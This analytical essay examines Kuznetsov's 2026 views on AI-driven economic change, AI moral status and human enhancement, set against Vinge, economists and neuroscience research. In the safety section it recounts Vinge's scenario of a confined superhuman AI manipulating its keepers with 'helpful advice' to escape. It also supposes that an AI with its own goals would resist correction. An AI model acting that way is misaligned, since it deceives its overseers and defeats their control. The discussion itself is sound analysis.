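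Kuznetsov still has a good reply, although he did not make it himself. An invention is only one step in changing how people live, and the slowest step limits how fast the change can happen. Suppose a new kind of power station takes five years to design and another five to license and build. If AI does the design work a hundred times faster, the design takes about 18 days, but the whole project still takes a little over five years, about half the original time. Even if the design took no time at all, the project would take five years unless licensing and building also became faster.

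Kapeliushnikov described a similar effect in the whole economy, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. When one sector becomes much more productive, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. The sectors that are hard to improve then make up a growing share and hold back overall growth. Farming in rich countries, for example, became so productive that it now makes up only a percent or two of the economy, and doubling its productivity again would barely raise national growth. If AI made research and software almost free, growth might similarly depend on care, construction and other work that still needed people.

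Kapeliushnikov also argued that if a singularity were close, the main economic indicators would already be moving unusually. He concluded that explosive growth, if it ever comes, will not come soon. This evidence is weaker than the argument about bottlenecks, because growth statistics measure what companies have already put to use. They would give little warning of a machine that first became able to replace researchers in 2027.

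The economists' forecasts he cited for the following decade vary widely. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in the leading countries, and McKinsey expected 1.5 to 3.4. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh thought total output in developed countries could double in ten years, or quadruple in a more aggressive scenario. The lower forecasts fit Kuznetsov's view of AI as a familiar kind of revolution, but no large developed economy has quadrupled its output in ten years.

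Bottlenecks also last only until machines can do the slow steps. Kapeliushnikov pointed out that human-level AI, as economists use the term, includes robots that can repair plumbing and look after children. Such robots could both design and build the power station. The remaining delays would come from laws, elections and people's reluctance to trust machines, so Kuznetsov's forecast is more likely to hold for government than for production.

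Even there, it assumes that people can delay the technology until they are ready. Vinge thought they could not, because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is too strong as a general rule, since many countries ban human cloning and nobody is known to have done it. But cloning a person gives a country no obvious advantage over its rivals, whereas better AI does.

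### Robots, work and the future of states

Kuznetsov said that basic conditions of life will change, including the division of labour between humans and machines, the length of life and the structure of society. He also expected new industries, new owners of infrastructure and new ways for people to coordinate. None of this is a forecast that robots will leave people without work or that states will disappear. This view is milder than his view in 2018, when he expected adapting to robots to be very painful.

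Vinge was more definite about work, expecting automation to replace higher and higher levels of jobs as the singularity approached, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. He thought the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true after many false alarms. In Kapeliushnikov's account of the full economic singularity, people become economically superfluous and have no influence on how the economy runs.

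Kuznetsov's mention of new infrastructure owners is relevant because the people who own the machines in such an economy receive most of the income. Vinge quoted the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Kuznetsov's account of resource rent in Russia gives some reason to take this seriously, since a government funded by taxes on automated factories, like one funded by oil, would not depend on its people's work.

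The comparison has limits, because Norway also lives partly on oil, and Kuznetsov said in 2018 that distributing the income had worked there and produced a fairly good standard of living. Much would therefore depend on the institutions a country had before the machines arrived. This fits his general view that forms of management matter as much as inventions, but it also suggests that countries hoping to build those institutions afterwards would be at a disadvantage.

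### Safety and loss of control

Kuznetsov said that as long as AI remains a tool, the question is about safety and control, not its rights. In his answer, he did not explain how to achieve safety or control, and he did not suggest a method of alignment (making an AI pursue what its developers intend), propose regulation or call for a pause.

Vinge argued that a superhuman machine could not be a tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways to control it, one of which was to lock it up and use only its answers. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to give the masters that led to freedom.

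The other way was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. His argument about confinement depends on the machine being far cleverer than its guards. It hardly applies to machines that are only slightly cleverer, which people might still be able to test and correct.

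Kuznetsov's clearest warning about autonomous machines concerned war. In 2018 he spoke of the tragedy that would follow if a fully robotised army met an army of humans. The danger in that scenario comes from an enemy whose robots obey it. Vinge, by contrast, feared machines that nobody could control, and he listed physical extinction as one of the possible outcomes.

In the 2026 interview, Kuznetsov said that people's attitude to AI may change "not necessarily" because a future AI revolts, but more likely because people themselves grasp how much has changed. Here he was explaining why people would reconsider the status of AI, without addressing how likely a revolt is, so the remark does not dismiss the fear of a revolt.

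Kuznetsov offered a historical pattern, but no plan, for how humanity should get through the transition. In 2018 he argued that latecomers can learn from the pioneers' mistakes, even those that end in technological and social catastrophes. He also said that, historically, whatever people fail to do by reason happens catastrophically. He was talking about Russia's failure to invest in robots, but the idea is close to his later account of technology breaking up a society that then rebuilds itself.

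This pattern only works if people survive the earlier mistakes. Russia could learn from British and American mistakes in industrialisation because those mistakes did not destroy the world. If one developer lost control of a superhuman AI, other countries might not get the chance to do better. Kuznetsov's precedents cannot show that such an accident is unlikely, since nobody in the age of the wheel or the early internet could have caused one. They are useful for the many smaller failures that societies can repair, such as fraud, unemployment or badly designed laws.

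### Could AI stop being property?

Kuznetsov thought that attitudes to AI would change if it gained memory, its own goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to make decisions. In the 22nd century, he said, the wish to keep an intelligent system in the status of a thing forever may look as archaic as the ancient practice of treating some people as property. Society would then have to draw a new boundary between a tool, a subject and a new kind of intelligent being. The magazine's headline refers to this comparison with a pun, since its Russian word for robot-owners, *robovladeltsy*, differs by one letter from the word for slave-owners.

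Kuznetsov objected to making the status of present AI systems permanent, and he predicted how later generations may judge the matter. He did not say that these systems deserve rights.

Kuznetsov did not say whether a system must meet all four of his conditions, or how fully. Read loosely, some of them are already met by AI agents in 2026, which can keep notes between tasks and choose their own next steps, but nobody concludes from this alone that these agents are slaves.

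It is harder to judge whether an AI's goals are its own. One could argue that they never are, because developers instill them through training, but people also get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing. Kuznetsov would need to explain what makes a goal belong to the one who pursues it.

Awareness could mean that a system can correctly report that it is a program, that a company owns it and that someone is testing it. It could also mean that the system has experiences, so that its situation can feel good or bad to it. Many philosophers think only the second kind of awareness gives a being interests that others can violate. Kuznetsov did not mention suffering, and the other conditions on his list describe an agent that acts, whether or not it feels anything.

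The comparison with slavery is strongest as a warning about self-interest. Slave-owners had economic reasons to believe that the people they owned did not matter morally, and the owners of AI systems will have similar reasons. The comparison is weaker as an argument that AI has the same claim to freedom. Slaves were human beings with the same needs as their owners, and nobody had to test their memory or goals to know this. Slaves also wanted to be free, whereas a developer might build an AI that wants to serve.

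Vinge had already imagined such a being, a "willing slave" a thousand times more capable than its owner, which could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time for itself. He also imagined human-level minds inside larger systems, some so single-mindedly devoted to their task that people today would consider them mentally ill. Kuznetsov's comparison does not cover minds like these, because if it is wrong to create them, the reason can't be that someone holds them against their will.

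It is also unclear what freedom would mean for a being that can be in many places at once. Vinge expected that superhuman minds could copy and merge parts of themselves. If a company made a million copies of a system, a court would have to decide whether they were one subject or a million, and whether deleting a copy did any harm.

A system that met Kuznetsov's conditions would also be harder to control, because its own goals would give it a motive to resist correction and its understanding of its situation would give it some idea of how to do so. People would still have to worry about safety once they began to worry about rights, and the two concerns would often conflict, since restricting the system might wrong it and releasing it might endanger everyone else. Human societies face a similar conflict when they imprison dangerous people, but they have courts to deal with it and know roughly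 what a person can do.

Kuznetsov expects the new order by about 2041 and the change in moral judgement sometime after 2100. If AI meets his conditions early in that period, people would build the new economy on systems that their descendants may regard as slaves. The longer the economy depended on these systems, the harder it would be to change their status.

Kuznetsov also assumes that human society will still draw the boundary. If Vinge is right, superhuman machines may instead have to decide how to treat humans. Vinge recalled a rule, which he attributed to Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He admired the rule but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it and that he found it hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

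## Human enhancement and whether human nature changes

The Vokrug Sveta interviewer also questioned Kuznetsov's statement that human nature stays the same when technology changes. Genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces, which let the brain exchange signals with a computer, make it possible to alter people directly, so the human mind might become very different. Kuznetsov replied that a cyborg, meaning a person whose mind works directly with a computer, would still be human, and so would an "elf" who lived for 500 years.

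Kuznetsov makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that a cyborg would have different abilities, because its memory, attention and speed of access to knowledge would change. The second is that its basic motives would stay much the same. The third is that wider communication, which cyborgs would have in abundance, makes societies more humane.

Kuznetsov was more certain about abilities and communication than about motives. He said that abilities would "of course" change and that the effect of communication was certain from history, but that motives "may" prove much more stable. He still concluded without qualification that the cyborg would not become a different being, though he admitted that nobody yet knows how people connected to computers would behave towards others.

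### The forecast of 2016

Ten years earlier, Kuznetsov had expected technology to change people more deeply. He wrote a chapter on world politics for Agamirzyan, Belousov and colleagues' *Вызов 2035* (2016) ("Challenge 2035"), a collection of essays and science fiction stories that Olimp-Business published on RVC's initiative. He opened the chapter by saying that the exponential development of new technologies was leading to a "qualitative rebirth" of society, the economy and the human being. He added that enough technologies had already accumulated to imply a change in human nature. The changes he listed as under way included much longer lives in developed countries, deeper communication through neurotechnology and the disappearance of language and cultural barriers. He also expected people to store experiences in memory blocks and sell them.

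Kuznetsov called one of the chapter's three possible futures "Singularity". In it, a few technology clusters like Silicon Valley, with perhaps 100–200 million inhabitants, pull far ahead of everyone else. Their scientists achieve technical telepathy and learn to separate a personality from its body, which brings "true immortality". Individuals then merge into communities of many personalities and take several centuries to learn to live this way. People elsewhere understand so little of this that they start a religion of "techno-enlightenment".

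Kuznetsov gave this future a medium probability because the means of governing the world lagged far behind the technology. He thought a long conflict between blocs of countries was more likely. His doubts in 2026 about the speed of social change therefore go back to at least 2016. His confidence in a stable human nature is newer, since the merged personalities of the 2016 scenario would be hard to describe as the old human being with better tools. He did not explain in the interview what had changed his mind.

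### What brain implants can do

Present implants are a long way from either version. In *The State of Clinical Trials of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2024), Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted only 67 people who had taken part in trials of such devices up to 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had enrolled 21 people by January 2026, and the number has probably risen since. Its users, most of whom are paralysed, move a computer cursor by thinking about movement, which lets them type, browse the internet and play games. Some have also controlled a robotic arm. By January 2026, a rival company, Synchron, had implanted ten people with a simpler device that surgeons insert through a blood vessel.

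The best results concern speech. Nicholas Card and colleagues, in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. A computer turned his attempts to speak into text from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with 97.5 percent accuracy. He conversed at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed. The implant helps him greatly, but it restores an ability that healthy people already have.

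These devices mainly carry information out of the brain. Kuznetsov's cyborg also needs information sent into the brain, which is much harder. Vsevolod Belousov, who directs a neuroscience institute at Pirogov University in Moscow, said in a discussion of neuroethics that nobody is close to plugging a flash drive into the cortex and loading the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. The brain evolved to take in information through the senses. But Belousov thought neurotechnology could strengthen people's natural ways of memorising, which fits Kuznetsov's claim about memory better than his claim about instant access to knowledge.

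Alexei Ossadtchi, who heads a centre for neural interfaces at HSE, is similarly cautious. *Alexei Ossadtchi in Forbes*, published by the HSE Center for Bioelectric Interfaces, summarises an interview in which he discussed why the technology is not yet a breakthrough and stressed that current devices build on decades of research and engineering.

The speed of human thought may also limit what better electrodes can achieve. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. The senses collect information about a hundred million times faster. If thought itself is the bottleneck, a direct link to a computer would save the time it takes to move the fingers or eyes but would not let anyone think much faster. The computer could do more of the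 thinking, as it already does for people who consult AI on a phone. Kuznetsov is probably right that cyborgs could do more, but most of the benefit might come from the AI rather than the implant.

### Would people want the same things?

Kuznetsov expects human motives to stay stable because he sees a human being as an adaptive creature who tries to satisfy needs. Once people have met their basic needs, they care more about creativity, justice, recognition and meaning. The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed a similar hierarchy of needs in 1943. In this view, greater powers move people further up the hierarchy, where they want the same things that rich and secure people want today.

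Historical experience appears to support him, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with genetic and neural engineering, which could act directly on human motives. Readers still understand the jealousy and ambition in ancient Greek plays, written long before people used electricity or antibiotics. It is no surprise that these motives survived, because the wheel, farming and the internet changed what people could do but left the brain's systems of reward and fear almost untouched.

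Medicine offers better evidence, and it shows that motives can change quickly. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in movement and reward. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating in 17 percent of those who took such drugs, compared with 7 percent of the others. The study surveyed patients only once, but doctors have also seen many patients lose these urges on a lower dose.

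Experiments on voles, which are small rodents, show that genes can matter too, though not always in the expected way. Male meadow voles mate with many females and form no lasting bonds. In *Enhanced Partner Preference in a Promiscuous Species* (2004), Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of a single gene to one area of the males' brains, and the animals began to prefer a familiar partner. Prairie voles normally live in pairs, and biologists long thought they needed the receptor for the hormone oxytocin to do so. In *Oxytocin Receptor Is Not Required for Social Attachment in Prairie Voles* (2023), Kristen Berendzen and colleagues removed the receptor, and the animals still formed pairs. Some motives apparently have enough biological support to persist without a part that seemed essential.

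Kuznetsov could reply that enhancement does not remove the needs behind the motives. A cyborg would still have to eat and sleep, could still be lonely, and would still depend on other people for recognition. An elf could still die in an accident and would have more years to lose. This is partly right, but a need affects behaviour only through the brain, so a motive can weaken while the need remains. People who take semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, need food as before but feel much less hunger. The reply also fails for the disembodied personalities in Kuznetsov's 2016 scenario, who would not need food at all.

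A better defence of Kuznetsov's view is that people would choose their own enhancements. Someone who loves their children has a strong reason to refuse a treatment that would end that love. Most people would probably buy a better memory and leave their deepest attachments alone, so the old motives would persist. This defence holds only while people choose their own treatments. Parents would choose genetic changes for their children, and an army might want soldiers who feel less fear.

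Companies are already interested in this market. T-invariant's *PUSIN for Putin* (2026) reports that Neiry, a fast-growing Russian neurotechnology firm, promises to begin developing ways to manage "fear, happiness levels, and motivation" by 2030. State development institutions and private investors support the firm. Neiry has only promised to start this work and may never succeed, but its planned products would manage what Kuznetsov expects to stay constant.

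In *Technological Achievements of the Future as the Path of Destruction*, Sergey Tsirel expects a more visible break. He assumes that scientists will experiment widely with the human genome in the 2030s and 2040s, and concludes that new subspecies of *Homo sapiens* will cause real problems by the 2070s or 2080s, or even the 2060s. He does not think this has to end tragically, but he predicts new kinds of inequality. His forecast does not strictly contradict Kuznetsov's, since two subspecies could have the same motives and might even fight because both wanted status and security.

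The psychologist Laura Carstensen has found that people with little time ahead of them give more weight to close relationships, while those who expect a long future care more about learning and new contacts. An elf with four centuries left might therefore go on behaving like a young person, which would support Kuznetsov's view. Long life could still change society enormously, even if people's motives stayed the same. Death helps to replace idle elites, much as Kuznetsov thought military shocks did, and officials who lived for 500 years could keep their posts for most of that time.

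### Does communication make societies more humane?

Kuznetsov said that in early cultures the words for "human" and "fellow tribesman" often meant the same thing, and that people did not regard those who spoke an incomprehensible language as human. The Russian word for Germans, *nemtsy*, reflects this old attitude, as it comes from a word for people who cannot speak. Contact between peoples gradually widened the range of people regarded as human. Kuznetsov argued that the internet continued this process by making foreign ways of life constantly visible. It allowed people to understand why others think and act differently, although it did not end hatred.

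In his view, AI also translates context, cultural codes and ways of reasoning, as well as words. For example, a Japanese manager who says a proposal "would be difficult" is often refusing it. A literal translation leaves a foreign partner hopeful, while an AI system can explain that the answer is no. Kuznetsov therefore thought a cyborg with constant access to such a system might have a natural circle of acquaintances that extends well beyond one language, country or even culture.

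The largest review of research on contact between groups, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact were less prejudiced. The relationship was consistent but modest, with an average correlation of about −0.21, which means contact accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in prejudice between people. Most of the studies were surveys, so some of the correlation may arise because tolerant people seek out contact.

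Experiments deal with this problem by choosing at random who has contact with the other group. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), found only 27 such experiments that measured prejudice at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations on average, so a typical participant was less prejudiced afterward than about 65 percent of the comparison group. The effect was clearly smaller for racial and ethnic prejudice, the kind that matters most for Kuznetsov's argument.

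It may also not extend beyond the people one meets. For *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur players displaced by the war to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslims. Six months after the season, players from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. They were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslim strangers, for instance by visiting a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul.

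The players in Iraq shared a goal and met as equals, two of the conditions under which the psychologist Gordon Allport expected contact to work. Merely seeing on the internet how other people live meets neither condition, and it can backfire. For *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that repeated messages from the other political side. After a month, the Republicans had become substantially more conservative, while the Democrats had hardly changed.

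Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on what a network shows its users and whom they would otherwise meet. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users of X saw for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Those who saw less felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), by Nejla Asimovic and colleagues, is more favourable to Kuznetsov. It reports that people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who left Facebook for a week thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, perhaps because they had few chances to meet members of those groups offline.

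History does not make the claim certain either. In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station urged its Hutu listeners to kill Tutsis. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad reception and attributed about 10 percent of the participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. Radio had widened communication, but only in one direction, and it served the people who controlled the transmitter.

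Kuznetsov knew of this danger. In 2018 he listed the manipulation of democracy through social networks among the world's unsolved problems. The two statements are compatible if communication helps in the long run but does harm along the way, though he did not say so in 2026. AI translation increases the tension, because a system that explains what foreigners mean can also make them seem more reasonable or more hostile than they are, and a user who doesn't know the language cannot check. In another chapter of *Вызов 2035*, Andrei Zotov warned that the most technologically advanced countries and corporations would be best able to manipulate the truth online. A cyborg who understood other cultures only through one company's AI would depend on that company to represent them honestly.

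Kuznetsov's "Singularity" scenario is a further counterexample. Technical telepathy gives its most advanced communities closer communication than any society has ever had, while the poorest regions of the world suffer bombing and biological attack. He compared the result to Laputa, the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels* whose rulers can crush rebellious towns below. In this scenario, telepathy brings people closer only to others in their network.

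### Is Kuznetsov a transhumanist?

In the 2026 interview Kuznetsov predicted what enhanced people would be like, but unlike a transhumanist, he did not urge anyone to seek enhancement or defend a right to it. He sounded hopeful about cyborgs, and in 2018 he treated longer life as part of what makes a civilisation more productive. But many people who approve of longer life do not want a brain implant, and a person can be hopeful about a technology without urging others to use it.

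The 2016 chapter comes closer to a recommendation. If the "Singularity" scenario came about, Kuznetsov wanted Russia to compete for one or two of the leading technology clusters, so that between a tenth and a sixth of its people could live at the highest level. He was advising a country on how to respond to a future he described in rather grim terms, and he gave similar advice for the other two scenarios.

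His belief that human motives stay constant also fits badly with some definitions of transhumanism. The philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky (2025), in *Гуманизм против трансгуманизма* ("Humanism against Transhumanism"), presents transhumanism as a radical alternative to classical humanism. Kuznetsov's cyborg, who still looks for justice, recognition and meaning, would fit the humanist tradition. Many transhumanists would accept such a cyborg too, so Kuznetsov could still be a transhumanist, but his view of human motives is no reason to call him one.

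Both versions of Kuznetsov's Startup Village biography call him a futurist. That label fits what he has said about enhancement, while calling him a transhumanist would credit him with a moral position he has not stated. Kurzweil, who co-founded Singularity University, expects people to merge with machines, but Kuznetsov's role as an ambassador for the university does not mean he shares that belief.
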